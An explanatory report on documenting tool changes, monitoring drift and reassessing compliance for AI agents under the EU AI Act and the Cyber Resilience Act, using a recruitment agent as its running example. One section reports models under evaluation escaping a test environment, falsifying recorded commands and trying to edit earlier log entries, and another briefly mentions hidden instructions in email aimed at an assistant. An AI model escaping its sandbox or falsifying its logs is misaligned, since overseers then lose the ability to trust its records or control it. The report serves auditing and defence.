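Suppose the log for one applicant shows that the agent fetched the application, called the document reader, saved a ranking and sent a rejection after a recruiter approved it. An investigator couldn't tell from this log whether the agent also had web search, because a tool that the agent never calls leaves no entry. Even unused, web search could have affected which other tools the model chose, because its definition would have been in the model's context.

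The log also leaves out permissions. The entry for the rejection would look the same whether the email tool could only send messages or could also read the recruiter's inbox. The recruiter's approval shows that someone checked this email, but not that the harness would have blocked it without approval.

Logs of tool calls can also record a failed call as an empty result. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent of the same name that investigates the causes of outages at Meta. The agent distinguishes between data, valid empty results, invalid or denied requests, and failures such as timeouts, and only the first two can count as evidence. If the recruitment agent's applicant database timed out and the log recorded "no qualifications found", an investigator might blame the applicant's CV for a technical fault.

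The law firm Bristows recommends recording both what an agent did and why it chose one tool over another. It warns that the model's written reasoning is unlikely to be enough, because it may not reflect what drove the agent's behaviour. A list of available tools is more dependable, since the harness can produce it without relying on the model's output.

### Snapshots of tools, memory and policies

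Nannini and colleagues propose that providers take versioned snapshots of an agent's operational state at set intervals, including its tool catalogue, memory and the policies in force. They want providers to be able to replay an earlier state to tell drift from ordinary variation.

For example, suppose the recruitment agent shortlisted 20% of applicants in January and 26% in March. The vendor reruns January's applications with the January snapshot and then with the March one:

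- If the January snapshot still shortlists about 20% and the March snapshot about 26%, a change in the agent's configuration is the likely cause.
- If both shortlist about 20%, the applicants in March were probably different.
- If both shortlist about 26%, something outside the snapshots has probably changed, such as the document reader.

The vendor would have to replace the email tool with a dummy so that the rerun didn't email anyone. It would also have to call the live document reader. Diviner's developers replay past investigations with saved tool responses. This makes two versions easier to compare but would hide a change in the document reader. Ghosh and colleagues add that a replay can't reproduce live permissions, usage limits or timing.

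Bristows recommends the same kind of snapshots, but it draws on the paper by Nannini and colleagues, so this is not independent support.

Periodic snapshots can miss tools that are connected only briefly. If a recruiter connects web search in the morning and removes it in the afternoon, a nightly snapshot won't include it. Even a snapshot every minute could miss the video-interview service, which the agent might find, use and disconnect within seconds.

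### Five linked records

Gertler and colleagues address this problem by combining snapshots with a record of each important change. Their October 2026 proposal consists of five linked records:

1. The release record describes the harness as the vendor ships it.
2. The declaration of changeable parts sets out what may and may not change later, as in the tool-change plan.
3. The run-start configuration is a copy or fingerprint of the settings in force when a run begins.
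4. The material-change record contains an entry for each significant change during the run.
5. The run-end state contains the final configuration and the outcome.

The release record identifies the model and describes eight components of the harness: planning, context and memory, tools, standing instructions, sandboxing, permissions, checks and monitoring, and the runtime, which handles things like retries and timeouts. For tools, the vendor has to keep a list of those that were actually enabled, with their schemas. Stating that the harness supports the Model Context Protocol isn't enough.

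Sandboxing and permissions have separate entries because they can fail separately. The sandbox is the technical boundary around the files, networks and programs the agent can reach, while permissions determine which actions inside that boundary need approval. A recruitment agent that never leaves the employer's systems could still delete an applicant's record without approval. If a program escapes the sandbox, an approval rule can't contain it. Readers couldn't tell which of these failures was possible from an entry that mentions only a "security layer".

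A change is material if it alters the configuration of any of the eight components, the choice of model, or the ability to keep and reverse changes. Each entry in the material-change record has to contain:

- the old and new values, or references to stored copies
- the person or software that requested the change
- the authorisation for it
- the period in which it was in force
- any reversal

For a coding agent, a run is often a single programming task, but a recruitment agent may work for months without an obvious start or end. Its vendor could start a new run for each combination of vacancy and recruiter. If only one recruiter had web search, the records would then show it. Even if the tools can't change during a run, the vendor needs a record at the start of each run in which a customer's settings differ from those in the release.

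Vendors may have to build much of this themselves. In an example based on public documentation for a 2025 version of Claude Code, Gertler and colleagues found that the product didn't produce any of the three run-level records in the proposed form. Its session logs, file comparisons and permission events allowed only a partial reconstruction of the changes.

They conclude that no enacted law prescribes such a record, citing the AI Act and laws in Colorado, California and South Korea. None of these laws prescribes the format, but the AI Act already requires high-risk providers to document some of the contents, such as how components fit together and which changes are pre-determined. A recruitment vendor could therefore use the five records to meet duties it already has.

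Gertler and colleagues look to benchmark leaderboards and institutional buyers for wider adoption. An employer could make the records a condition of buying the recruitment agent. But the format is still untested, and its designers describe the eight components as a starting point for researchers to revise.

### Cards and bills of materials

Several existing formats cover some of the same information. The table's descriptions of the three kinds of card follow Gertler and colleagues. A bill of materials lists what a product contains.

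| Format | What it captures | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent card | The agent's roles, memory, tools, communication protocols, monitoring and governance | Usually at release |
| HarnessCard | The harness configuration, with permissions and sandboxing in one field | Once, at publication |
| Rollout card | Evaluation records and reporting rules, with a list of changes, who made them, old and new values, and reversals | During an evaluation |
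| Software bill of materials | Software components and their versions | Usually at each release |
| AI bill of materials | Software components, models and datasets | Usually at each release |
| Five linked records | The harness, what may change, and what did change | At release and at the start, during and at the end of each run |

An agent card for the recruitment agent would be out of date the day HR connected the performance-review database. Rollout cards track changes much better, but they are meant to document evaluations, and an employer needs the same information about ordinary use. Gertler and colleagues suggest extending the existing cards or linking the new records to them, which would spare vendors from maintaining two descriptions of the same tools.

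A software bill of materials can help a vendor find every release affected by a security flaw in a code library. It might list the library behind a connector, but not whether a recruiter had switched the connector on or what data it could reach. Nannini and colleagues include a software bill of materials among the duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers networked software products but may not cover an agent sold purely as a web service.

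### Two projects that record their tools

*ETA* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2026) presents OpenETA, software that lets language models operate robots. It has 44 registered tools, of which 16 only read information, 12 plan, nine keep records and seven change the robot's surroundings. For each release, a script produces a snapshot of the tools' names, categories, side effects and input schemas, along with fingerprints of key source files. If anyone adds, removes or reclassifies a tool, or changes a schema, the check on the project's published report fails.

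The check on reclassification would be useful for the recruitment agent too. A calendar tool might keep its name but change from finding free times to booking them, and the vendor would then want to retest it. The vendor should also include each tool's plain-English description in the snapshot, since the model uses it to decide when to call the tool.

OpenETA's fingerprints show only what the source code declares, so each experiment needs a separate record of the software installed on the test computer. The project's earlier experiments on self-improvement didn't consistently record which model had planned the robot's actions. The measured success rates were still valid, but Chen and colleagues couldn't attribute them to an exact model version.

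Their check protects a publication, so it doesn't show how to track tools that appear while an agent is working. Diviner tracks these tools. It divides an investigation among several workers, each with a limited set of tools for its own question. A worker can search Meta's internal registry and add another tool for its own use. Diviner records the tools actually given to each worker at the start, then the identifier and version of each tool a worker adds, at the time it is added.

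Diviner runs several thousand investigations a month in response to alerts, so this kind of recording is practical at scale. But Diviner can add only registered tools, each of which has an owner and a version number. The video-interview service that the recruitment agent finds in an outside registry may have neither. According to Ghosh and colleagues, registration establishes a tool's identity and review history, but not that the tool is correct or that the agent is allowed to use it. The service behind the tool therefore still checks every request.

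### Detecting a change behind the same name

While the agent is in use, the harness can detect an edited tool description by using the fingerprints (hashes) in the technical file. Each time it fetches the tool list, it puts each tool's name, description and input schema into a fixed order, computes the fingerprint and compares it with the approved one. If the description of web search changes from "Search the web for public information" to "Search the web before ranking any applicant", the two fingerprints will differ. Without the fixed order, the fingerprint could also change when a server only rearranged the fields.

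A fingerprint doesn't reveal what changed, so the vendor needs to keep the full text of both definitions.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes a similar check on the agent as a whole. A separate program blocks the agent from starting if the fingerprint of the agent's definition has changed. The program also logs the version of the rules in force at each step, so an investigator can tell why it allowed an action. The paper reports no experiments, and Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing software of this kind.

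Pinning goes further than detecting changes by making the harness accept only an approved version of a tool. The vendor can pin a fingerprint of the tool's code if the tool runs on its own servers. If another company runs the tool, the vendor can pin only the connector and the definition, so it won't detect a rewrite like the document reader's.

The vendor can look for such changes by sending the document reader the same test CVs every day and comparing the summaries with stored ones. If a change affects a share p of CVs, the probability that a random sample of n test CVs includes at least one affected CV is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a change that affects 2% of CVs, this probability is about 64% with 50 test CVs and about 95% with 150. Repeating the test with the same CVs doesn't increase it, so it makes sense to choose some of them deliberately, for example CVs with career breaks or unusual layouts.

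If the reader's summaries normally vary from day to day, the vendor will need to compare their contents and the resulting rankings instead of the exact wording. A hostile operator might also recognise the test CVs and return the old summaries for them.

OpenETA's rules for experiments include recording the period in which requests were made to hosted models that may change. The recruitment vendor could do the same for the document reader. If the supplier later disclosed that it had replaced the reader on 3 March, the vendor could find every ranking that used the new version.

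The table compares these methods for the five changes in the recruitment example, assuming the recruiter's web search and the video service are both gone before the nightly snapshot.

| Change | Log of tool calls | Nightly snapshot | Record of changes as they happen | Daily test CVs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calendar update | Only if the log includes versions | Yes, if the version or definition changes | Yes | No |
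| Performance-review database | After the first call | Yes | Yes | Unlikely |
| Web search | If the agent uses it | No | Yes | No |
| Video-interview analysis | Yes, but perhaps not its permissions | No | Yes | No |
| Rewritten document reader | No | No | Only if the supplier announces it | Often |

### A change record for web search

In the invented record below, one recruiter adds web search to the recruitment agent for a few hours. The vendor hasn't yet blocked connectors outside its plan.

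| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Run | Vacancy V-208, recruiter R-17, started 8 March 2028 at 09:15 |
| Release | Recruitment agent 4.2 |
| Old value | Four tools, configuration fingerprint 51be08 |
| New value | Five tools, configuration fingerprint a803f2. The new tool is "web_search", definition fingerprint c27d94, with the full definition in storage. Its operator publishes no version number. |
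| Permissions | The tool can send search terms and read public pages without approval. Its results can reach the model when it ranks applicants. |
| Requested by | Recruiter R-17, on the connector settings page |
| Authorised by | No individual. The employer's settings allow recruiters to add tools. |
| In force | 10:42 to 14:05 |
| Reversal | An administrator switched the tool off at 14:05. The harness deleted the search results from the agent's notes at 14:20. |
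| In the assessed baseline | No |
| Recorded by | The vendor's connection server, which the agent can't edit. The employer's network log confirms the times. |
| Linked records | Log entries for 23 searches about nine applicants, and a recruiter's review of those nine rankings |

The rows on permissions, the assessed baseline and the recorder are additions to the fields that Gertler and colleagues specify for a change. The permissions row is particularly important because web search is probably a substantial modification if its results can influence the ranking. An entry such as "Web search enabled, 8 March" would not record whether they can, which is the fact the vendor most needs.

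The authorisation row shows that nobody at the employer specifically approved the tool, but that the employer's settings allowed the recruiter to add it. This would be useful evidence if the vendor and the employer later disagreed about who had modified the agent. If the agent had found the tool itself, the record would list the agent and its task as the requester, and the rule that let it search a registry as the authorisation.

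After the tool was switched off at 14:05, its search results stayed in the agent's notes for another 15 minutes, and the rankings of nine applicants might have depended on them. The record therefore needs links to those rankings as well as the time the tool was switched off.

### Trade secrets

A detailed description of a harness could help competitors copy it. Gertler and colleagues reply that vendors can publish fingerprints instead of source code or private prompts, and let authorised inspectors see the material behind them. This should satisfy most vendors of high-risk systems, because the AI Act requires them to show their documentation to authorities, which have confidentiality duties, rather than to the public.

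It doesn't fully solve the problem between companies. The document reader's operator may refuse to show the recruitment vendor its code, and the employer may not want the vendor to know which internal databases it has connected. The employer could describe the data and permissions in general terms without giving the databases' addresses or contents. Chen and colleagues take a similar approach with OpenETA. Its public records omit service addresses and login details, and its restricted records must include a reason for the restriction.

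### Personal data

Logs meant to protect applicants can also expose their data. Kaptein and colleagues suggest storing logs in two tiers. In the first tier, the company would always keep basic information, such as which tool the agent called and which rule applied, and many staff could see it. In the second, the company would keep the content of each step under stricter controls, for investigating incidents. For the recruitment agent, the first tier should use an applicant number instead of a name, though the number will usually still be personal data if the employer can match it to someone.

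Memory snapshots are more difficult because they may copy everything the agent has remembered about an applicant. According to Nannini and colleagues, the Spanish data protection authority's guidance from February 2026 says that agents' memory should be kept separate for different users and purposes, with strict retention periods and a way to erase personal data. An employer that deletes notes about an applicant from the live memory but keeps them in 30 nightly snapshots hasn't erased them.

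The vendor can reduce the problem by clearing the agent's memory after each vacancy and keeping applicants' data in a separate store that the snapshots refer to. After a deletion, the vendor could no longer replay the affected rankings exactly, but it could keep a record of the deletion so that an investigator would know why a replay gave a different result.

### The cost of storage

A record of everything an agent reads and writes could become very large. The five-record proposal avoids this by recording material changes instead of every tool call and output.

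Suppose a complete description of the recruitment agent's configuration takes 100 kilobytes and the agent runs 1,000 times a day. Storing a full copy for every run would take about 365 gigabytes over ten years. The vendor could instead store each different configuration once and record only its 32-byte fingerprint with each run. Over the same ten years, the fingerprints would take about 117 megabytes and the configurations, at two new ones a week, about 104 megabytes.

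Storage space is therefore a weak reason not to record the tool list. Saving the tool responses needed for replays would take much more, and people would still have to spend time reviewing the changes.

### Records that the agent could falsify

If an agent can edit its own settings, it may also be able to leave a change out of the record. Gertler and colleagues cite an independent investigation of OpenAI's July 2026 incident, in which models under evaluation broke out of their test environment. It found that the agents had shared techniques for making the recorded commands differ from the ones they executed. About 7% of the transcripts examined contained such falsifications, all small. Some agents also tried to alter earlier entries, but the investigators didn't establish that any had succeeded.

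The usual protection is to store the record where the agent can't write and make it append-only, meaning that software can add entries but can't change existing ones. This protects entries after they arrive, but the agent can still submit a false entry or none at all. Gertler and colleagues therefore recommend recording each change at the point where it takes effect and comparing the record with independent observations. At the start of each run, the recorder should identify itself and the initial configuration. Numbering the entries would then make gaps easier to detect.

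For the recruitment agent, the vendor's connection server could record new tools, and the employer's mail service could independently count the emails sent. If the mail service had sent 60 messages and the agent's log contained only 58, someone would need to find the other two.

The vendor can't independently observe the code on the document reader's servers, and it should state this in the record. Otherwise an auditor might take a lack of entries about the reader as evidence that the reader hadn't changed.

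## Monitoring accumulated change and reopening the assessment

Records of tool changes are useful only if someone reads them and compares the running agent with the one described in the technical file. Article 72 of the AI Act gives the provider this job. The provider also has to recognise when the differences require a new assessment, and then carry one out.

### What the provider and the deployer must monitor

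Article 72, in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, requires the provider to actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that the provider can evaluate whether the system still complies. The monitoring plan is part of the technical file, so the provider needs it before selling the system. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template. The duties start for recruitment systems three months later, so a vendor that waits for the template may have little time to prepare.

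Where relevant, monitoring must include the system's interaction with other AI systems. For the recruitment agent, this would cover the document reader (if it uses AI to summarise CVs) and the video-interview service. In the hospital example, the vendor of the ward alarm would have to watch for changes in the risk scores the alarm receives, even if the alarm's own software stayed the same.

Much of the data has to come from deployers. Article 26 requires them to monitor the system on the basis of the instructions for use and, where relevant, to inform the provider. Two situations are more urgent:

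- If a deployer has reason to think that using the system according to the instructions may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the authority and the provider or distributor without undue delay.
- If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

A breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights counts as a serious incident, so a discriminatory rejection could qualify. The provider must normally report a serious incident to the authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

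The first of these duties works poorly for added tools. An employer that connected a database against the instructions could argue that the duty to suspend use did not apply, because it was not using the agent "in accordance with the instructions". The vendor can partly make up for this by using the instructions to ask employers to report regularly on new connectors, complaints, and rankings that recruiters overruled.

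### Setting limits against the assessed baseline

The Act has no figures for how far a system's performance may move. In early 2026, Nannini and colleagues reported that the AI Office had published no guidance on agents whose behaviour changes while they run. The vendor therefore has to choose its own limits and justify them in the technical file. These are invented limits for the recruitment agent:

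| Measure | Assessed baseline | Investigate | Restrict the agent and review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on 1,000 fixed test CVs | 90% | 2 points lower | More than 3 points lower |
| Shortlisting rate for each group on the same CVs | 20% | 2 points lower | More than 3 points lower |
| Rankings that recruiters overrule | 5% | Below 2% or above 8% | Above 12% |
| Tools outside the technical file | None | Not applicable | Any |

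The third row has a lower limit because recruiters who overrule almost nothing may have stopped checking.

Fixed test CVs show whether the agent has changed, but not whether the applicants have. According to Ferrario and Hatherley, engineers usually check for changes in the applicants by comparing incoming data with the data used to develop the model and raising an alarm when the statistical difference exceeds a threshold. Fixed thresholds often work badly in changing conditions, so some teams use thresholds that adapt to normal variation. Adaptive thresholds are good for catching sudden faults, but one that keeps adjusting to last month's results can miss a slow decline. The limits for legal compliance should therefore stay fixed to the assessed baseline.

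### Rath's Agent Stability Index

The vendor has no test with known right answers for much of what an agent does. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes measuring how far the behaviour of a group of cooperating agents has moved from where it started, using an Agent Stability Index that combines 12 measures in four groups.

| Group | Weight | The three measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responses (C) | 0.30 | Similarity of answers to equivalent inputs, stability of the written reasoning, match between confidence and accuracy |
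| Tool use (T) | 0.25 | Which tools the agents call, in what order, with what arguments |
| Coordination (I) | 0.25 | Agreement between agents, messages needed to hand over a task, whether each agent keeps to its role |
| Behavioural boundaries (B) | 0.20 | Length of output, new kinds of error, how often people intervene |

Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability. The index is 0.30C + 0.25T + 0.25I + 0.20B, where each letter is the average of one group of measures. The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. The index is calculated over rolling windows of 50 interactions and triggers an alarm if it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

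Rath tested the index on 847 simulated workflows in business automation, financial analysis and compliance monitoring. The index fell below 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions, and the decline later sped up. Stable systems completed 87.3% of tasks, compared with 50.6% for drifted ones. In a separate test, the index fell from 0.94 to 0.67 over 200 interactions without countermeasures, but only to 0.89 when the simulation summarised old history, steered work away from drifting agents and showed agents examples from the baseline period.

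These results don't show how fast a deployed agent drifts, because the rates depend on how the simulation models the agents' behaviour. The simulated agents also imitated models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are long out of date. Rath reports that drifted systems needed about three times as many human interventions, but this comparison is partly circular because the intervention rate is one of the 12 measures that define drift.

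The index can also miss a collapse in tool use, which matters when tools are added. If all three tool-use measures fell to zero and every other measure stayed perfect, the index would be exactly 0.75, and the alarm would not go off. A single recruitment agent has no coordination to measure, so its vendor would have to drop the coordination measures and rescale the other weights. The same collapse would then give 0.67 and trigger the alarm.

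The vendor should also replace the baseline with the tests from the conformity assessment. If HR connected the performance-review database on installation day, the first 20 interactions would already include it, and its use would count as normal. With the new baseline, the tool-use measures could be a useful early warning. An agent that suddenly starts opening each application twice has probably changed, even if its accuracy hasn't. But the index can't show whether a change is harmful, and none of its measures concerns fairness.

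### Why small updates need a running total

Suppose the vendor accepts any update that lowers the recruitment agent's accuracy by at most one point, and its technical file allows a total fall of three points. The vendor then releases five updates that each lower accuracy by 0.8 points.

| Release | Accuracy | Change from the previous release | Change from the baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assessed version | 90.0% | | |
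| Update 1 | 89.2% | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Update 2 | 88.4% | −0.8 | −1.6 |
| Update 3 | 87.6% | −0.8 | −2.4 |
| Update 4 | 86.8% | −0.8 | −3.2 |
| Update 5 | 86.0% | −0.8 | −4.0 |

Every update passes, but the agent is outside its overall limit from the fourth update onwards. After the fifth, it makes about 400 more mistakes per 10,000 applicants than the version the vendor assessed.

Small losses are also hard to measure one at a time. If an update switches 5% of the decisions between right and wrong and lowers accuracy by 0.8 points, a test on 1,000 CVs gives a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 2.2 points to a gain of about 0.6. The vendor could reasonably conclude that nothing had happened, and would need about 48,000 CVs to rule out a loss of more than one point. The total loss is much easier to detect. If 10% of the decisions differ between the assessed version and the fifth update,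 the same 1,000 CVs show a loss of about 2.1 to 5.9 points.

There is a good case for treating the fourth update as the substantial modification because it takes the agent past the limit in the file, even though the earlier updates caused most of the change. The vendor might argue that it never made a substantial modification, since the definition refers to "a change" and each change was small, but the baseline in the definition is the initial conformity assessment, not the previous release.

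### Periodic review and its cost

CERRE suggests a periodic check on accumulated updates as a "backstop" for this problem. Routine development could continue between checks. CERRE recommends weighing the check against the extra compliance burden, which it doesn't estimate.

Monitoring accumulated change adds little work for anything the vendor already tests. The vendor runs the tests for each release anyway and only has to compare the results with the baseline as well as with the previous release. If 100 of the 1,000 decisions differ from the baseline and a person spends three minutes on each, the review takes five hours.

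Permissions, human oversight and intended purpose take longer to review, because someone has to read the change records and perhaps ask each employer how it uses the agent. This could take days, but this part of the review is the most likely to find something the tests missed. Over a year, an employer might give the agent access to internal applications, then to staff records, and then stop requiring approval for routine emails, without any of these changes lowering the accuracy score.

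With one update a month, the agent in the table exceeds its limit in month four. The vendor would discover this in month six if it reviewed quarterly, and in month twelve if it reviewed annually. It should therefore compare test results with the baseline at every release and review the rest every quarter, or sooner after a set number of changes. It can't wait until the next review to act on a bad result, because Article 20 requires immediate corrective action once a provider has reason to think its system doesn't comply.

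### Reopening the assessment

Suppose the vendor's test CVs reveal that the rewritten document reader now leaves out career breaks and that parents have dropped in the rankings. The vendor is still the provider, and it judges the change substantial. It then has eight things to do:

1. Stop or restrict the tool. The vendor switches the reader off, and recruiters read the CVs themselves. It saves a snapshot first.
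2. Identify the affected requirements. Here they are probably risk management, accuracy, human oversight and the information for deployers. Bias belongs on the list as well.
3. Repeat the affected tests.
4. Update the technical file, including the description of the reader, the risks, the test reports and the monitoring plan.
5. Assess the agent again. For recruitment, the vendor does this itself, by the same procedure as before the first sale.
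6. Sign a new declaration of conformity, with a reference that identifies the new version.
7. Update the EU database, including the new declaration and instructions. If the agent now uses different data, the description of its inputs has to change too.
8. Inform the employers that use the agent.

Saving a snapshot first is especially important after a serious incident. Until the provider has informed the authorities, Article 73 forbids any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An engineer who clears the agent's memory to see whether the fault disappears could destroy the evidence.

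The Blue Guide lets the vendor reuse tests and documents for aspects that the modification doesn't affect, but with an agent it is easy to reuse too much. Tests of the email tool's permissions are still valid, but tests of what the emails contain may not be, because the model writes the emails after reading the summaries. As a rough guide, the vendor can reuse tests of limits that software enforces, but tests of the model's choices need at least a sample of new runs.

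The vendor should be careful about trying the new version on a few real customers, because CERRE notes that this could count as deploying the modified system, which would itself require a new assessment. The Act's exemption for research and testing doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, and the regulated route for such tests requires a testing plan, registration and informed consent, among other safeguards. The vendor can avoid this problem by testing the new version on stored CVs instead.

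If the supplier restores the old reader, the agent matches its assessed baseline again. The Act doesn't address this case, but a new assessment would serve little purpose. The vendor would still have to rerun the affected rankings.

If a notified body issued a certificate, the provider must report both the relevant changes it plans and those it learns about, including a supplier's changes. The notified body can demand more tests or run its own. Certificates for the uses listed in Annex III last at most four years, and extending them requires a reassessment. A recruitment vendor's own assessment has no expiry date, which makes a periodic review more valuable.

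### What deployers need to know

The Act requires the provider to keep the instructions correct and to inform deployers of corrective action. It doesn't expressly require the provider to notify deployers of every update that leaves the system compliant. Such updates can still cause update opacity, the problem Ferrario and Hatherley describe.

The main example is a hospital system that recommends where to treat stroke patients. After eight months of use, the provider retrains it because the hospital's scanners have new firmware. Overall performance improves slightly and the system stays within its limits, but it now recommends a transfer more often for some elderly patients. Four days later, a doctor who doesn't know about the update keeps for observation a patient who should have been transferred, and the patient deteriorates. The provider can show that the system complied and the hospital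 can show that it trained its staff, but neither can show that the doctor knew what had changed.

Under a proposed rule for notifying users, the provider compares current measurements with those at the original deployment and issues a notice if the difference exceeds a threshold stricter than the compliance limit. With a threshold of two points, the recruitment vendor would issue its first notice after the third update in the table.

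Comparing each release with the fixed baseline reveals gradual change but can miss a sudden improvement. If a sixth update raised accuracy from 86% to 89.5%, the agent would be only half a point below its baseline, and the rule would not require a notice. Recruiters who had learned to distrust the fifth version would keep overruling good rankings. The vendor should therefore also compare each release with the last version it told users about.

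A notice should cover changes in performance (especially for particular groups), changes in how often the system makes each recommendation, any new limits on its use, and the reason for the update in plain language. Ferrario and Hatherley recommend different amounts of detail for different readers. For a new document reader that handles unusual CV layouts better, the vendor might provide the following:

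| Reader | Information | Form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recruiters | The agent now handles unusual CV layouts better, so they should stop correcting for them by hand | A short notice beside the ranking, which they confirm they have read |
| HR managers | Shortlisting rates for each group before and after, and the reason for the update | A one-page summary |
| Auditors | Versions, test reports, and a record of who confirmed the notice | The full records |

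Ferrario and Hatherley haven't tested whether such notices improve decisions. Recruiters may click through them without reading, so a confirmation proves only that the notice appeared. If the agent starts evaluating existing staff, Article 26 also requires the employer to inform the affected workers and their representatives beforehand.

### What an authority can demand

An investigation may begin with a complaint, which Article 85 allows anyone to make if they have grounds to think someone has infringed the Act. Article 86 may also give a rejected applicant the right to have the employer clearly explain the agent's role in the decision. The employer will struggle to do so if it doesn't know which tools the agent had.

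If the authority makes a reasoned request, the provider must give it all the information needed to demonstrate compliance, along with the logs the provider controls. A market surveillance authority can also get full access to the documentation and the training and testing data, where this is relevant and necessary for its work. It can see the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. Bodies that enforce equality law can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority, and can ask it to organise tests if the documents don't show whether that law was broken.

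If the AI Office supervises the vendor, it can also order the vendor to preserve data and documents and to explain how the agent works.

If an authority finds that a system presents a risk and doesn't comply, it can require the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days or less. If the company hasn't kept a record of its tool changes, that is very little time to reconstruct a year of them from emails and supplier invoices.

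The provider has to demonstrate compliance, and without a dated tool list it can't show that the agent had only the four assessed tools when it rejected a particular applicant. Missing records don't prove that the agent discriminated or that anyone modified it, but they can be a breach in themselves. If the technical file isn't available, Article 83 lets the authority, without proof of harm, order the provider to fix this and restrict or ban the system if it doesn't. An outdated file is arguably still "available", but it breaches the duty to keep the file up to date. A vendor that handed over a four-tool file for an agent it knew had seven could also be fined for supplying misleading information.

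## Records required of systems outside the high-risk rules

Many agents don't need the AI Act's technical file. An office assistant that drafts documents, summarises meetings and answers employees' questions is normally outside the high-risk rules, provided its vendor has consistently excluded uses such as recruitment. The Act then mainly requires the vendor to tell people they are dealing with AI and to mark generated content, but it doesn't require a record of the assistant's tools.

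Other laws do require records, and a system's tools can determine which of those laws apply. In the overview by Nannini and colleagues, an accounting agent that processes invoices falls mainly under data protection law. If it also assesses people's creditworthiness, it becomes high-risk, and if it gives investment advice, financial services law may apply too. Connecting the agent to a credit bureau could therefore change its legal position more than completely rewriting its invoice software.

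### The model inside the agent

When an agent is built on another company's model, the AI Act regulates the system and the model separately. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required providers of general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, to document each model's architecture, training process, data, computing power and test results. They must give this documentation to the AI Office on request. They must also give companies that build products on the model a shorter set of information, including how the model can interact with outside software. Open-source models are exempt from these duties unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

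The shorter set of documentation might say that the model can call tools and describe the format of those calls. It wouldn't list the office assistant's tools, which the model's provider may not know.

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company can't find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. The new provider has to document only its own modification.

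Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. A model with 100 billion parameters and 5 trillion training tokens therefore took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which puts the threshold at 10²⁴. Fine-tuning this model on a billion tokens of company documents takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a thousandth of the threshold. Connecting it to every mailbox in the company adds nothing to the total, because the guidelines count only training and not the computing power the model uses to read tool definitions and emails.

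The threshold is reasonable for its purpose. A description of the training data is still accurate after someone adds a connector, and an employer couldn't usefully document a model it never trained. But the Act requires no equivalent record of the system. In one of CERRE's examples, a vendor adds planning and outside tools to a general-purpose chat system. The model's documentation may stay the same, and the system may have none unless it becomes high-risk.

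The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models partly fills this gap for models with systemic risk. It lists access to tools as a source of risk that providers should consider, so a company that has signed it may have to revisit its risk assessment when it gives a model new tools.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", whether or not they use AI. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), most duties begin on 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026.

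Each product needs technical documentation, which the manufacturer must keep for at least ten years. SpringLex's *Annex VII Content of the Technical Documentation* (2024) reproduces the list of contents, including the intended purpose and the software versions that affect security compliance. The manufacturer must also draw up a software bill of materials covering at least the product's top-level dependencies, according to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu. If the vendor adds an email connector to the office assistant, the code library behind it may be a new dependency that belongs in the bill. The bill stays the same if an administrator switches on a connector already in the software.

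An agent sold only as an online service usually falls outside the Act. The Commission's guidance distinguishes software that users obtain and run on their own devices from software they access remotely. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a phone app or browser extension is a product, but a web application that people use only through a browser is not, unless it supports a product's functions.

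A desktop app for the office assistant could therefore bring the online service behind it into scope. Schutzwerk's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), from a security company, sets out three conditions:

- The service processes data at a distance.
- The product could not perform one of its functions without that processing.
- The manufacturer developed the service's software or was responsible for its development.

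The vendor's own service would meet all three if the app relied on it to answer questions. An outside company's email service normally wouldn't, because the vendor didn't develop it, but the vendor would still have to assess it as a dependency.

### When a new tool makes the product a new one

The Cyber Resilience Act defines substantial modification as a change after sale that affects compliance with its security requirements or alters the intended purpose that the manufacturer assessed. This resembles the AI Act's definition, but the European Commission's March draft, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), compares the change with the original risk assessment rather than the initial conformity assessment, which may make it easier to plan for a later tool. In one of the draft's examples, a messaging app adds group chats that its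 original risk assessment already covered, so the update is not a substantial modification.

The Commission approved the content of the final guidance on 27 July 2026. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, formal adoption was to follow once all language versions were available, although Orrick describes the guidance as adopted. The wording is probably final, but the guidance isn't binding.

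The draft suggested considering whether a software update does any of the following, and the law firms Lewis Silkin and SKW Schwarz report essentially the same criteria in the final text:

- introduces new routes for threats, such as interfaces or outside dependencies
- enables new attack scenarios
- changes the likelihood of attacks the manufacturer had already identified
- changes the potential impact of those attacks

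Access to staff email could do all four. The connector is a new interface, and an outsider could send an employee a message with hidden instructions for the assistant. Previously, the outsider might have had to get a file onto the company's systems. A successful attack could also expose years of correspondence. The update is not automatically a substantial modification, but the vendor would have to reassess the risks and check whether its original assessment had foreseen them.

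The size of the change doesn't matter. In another of the draft's examples, adding a "remember me" login is a substantial modification because the manufacturer hadn't considered that someone might steal the stored login tokens. In a third, an update changes the intended purpose of an app that organises emails and documents by letting it profile the user and decide for itself which content to prioritise or suppress.

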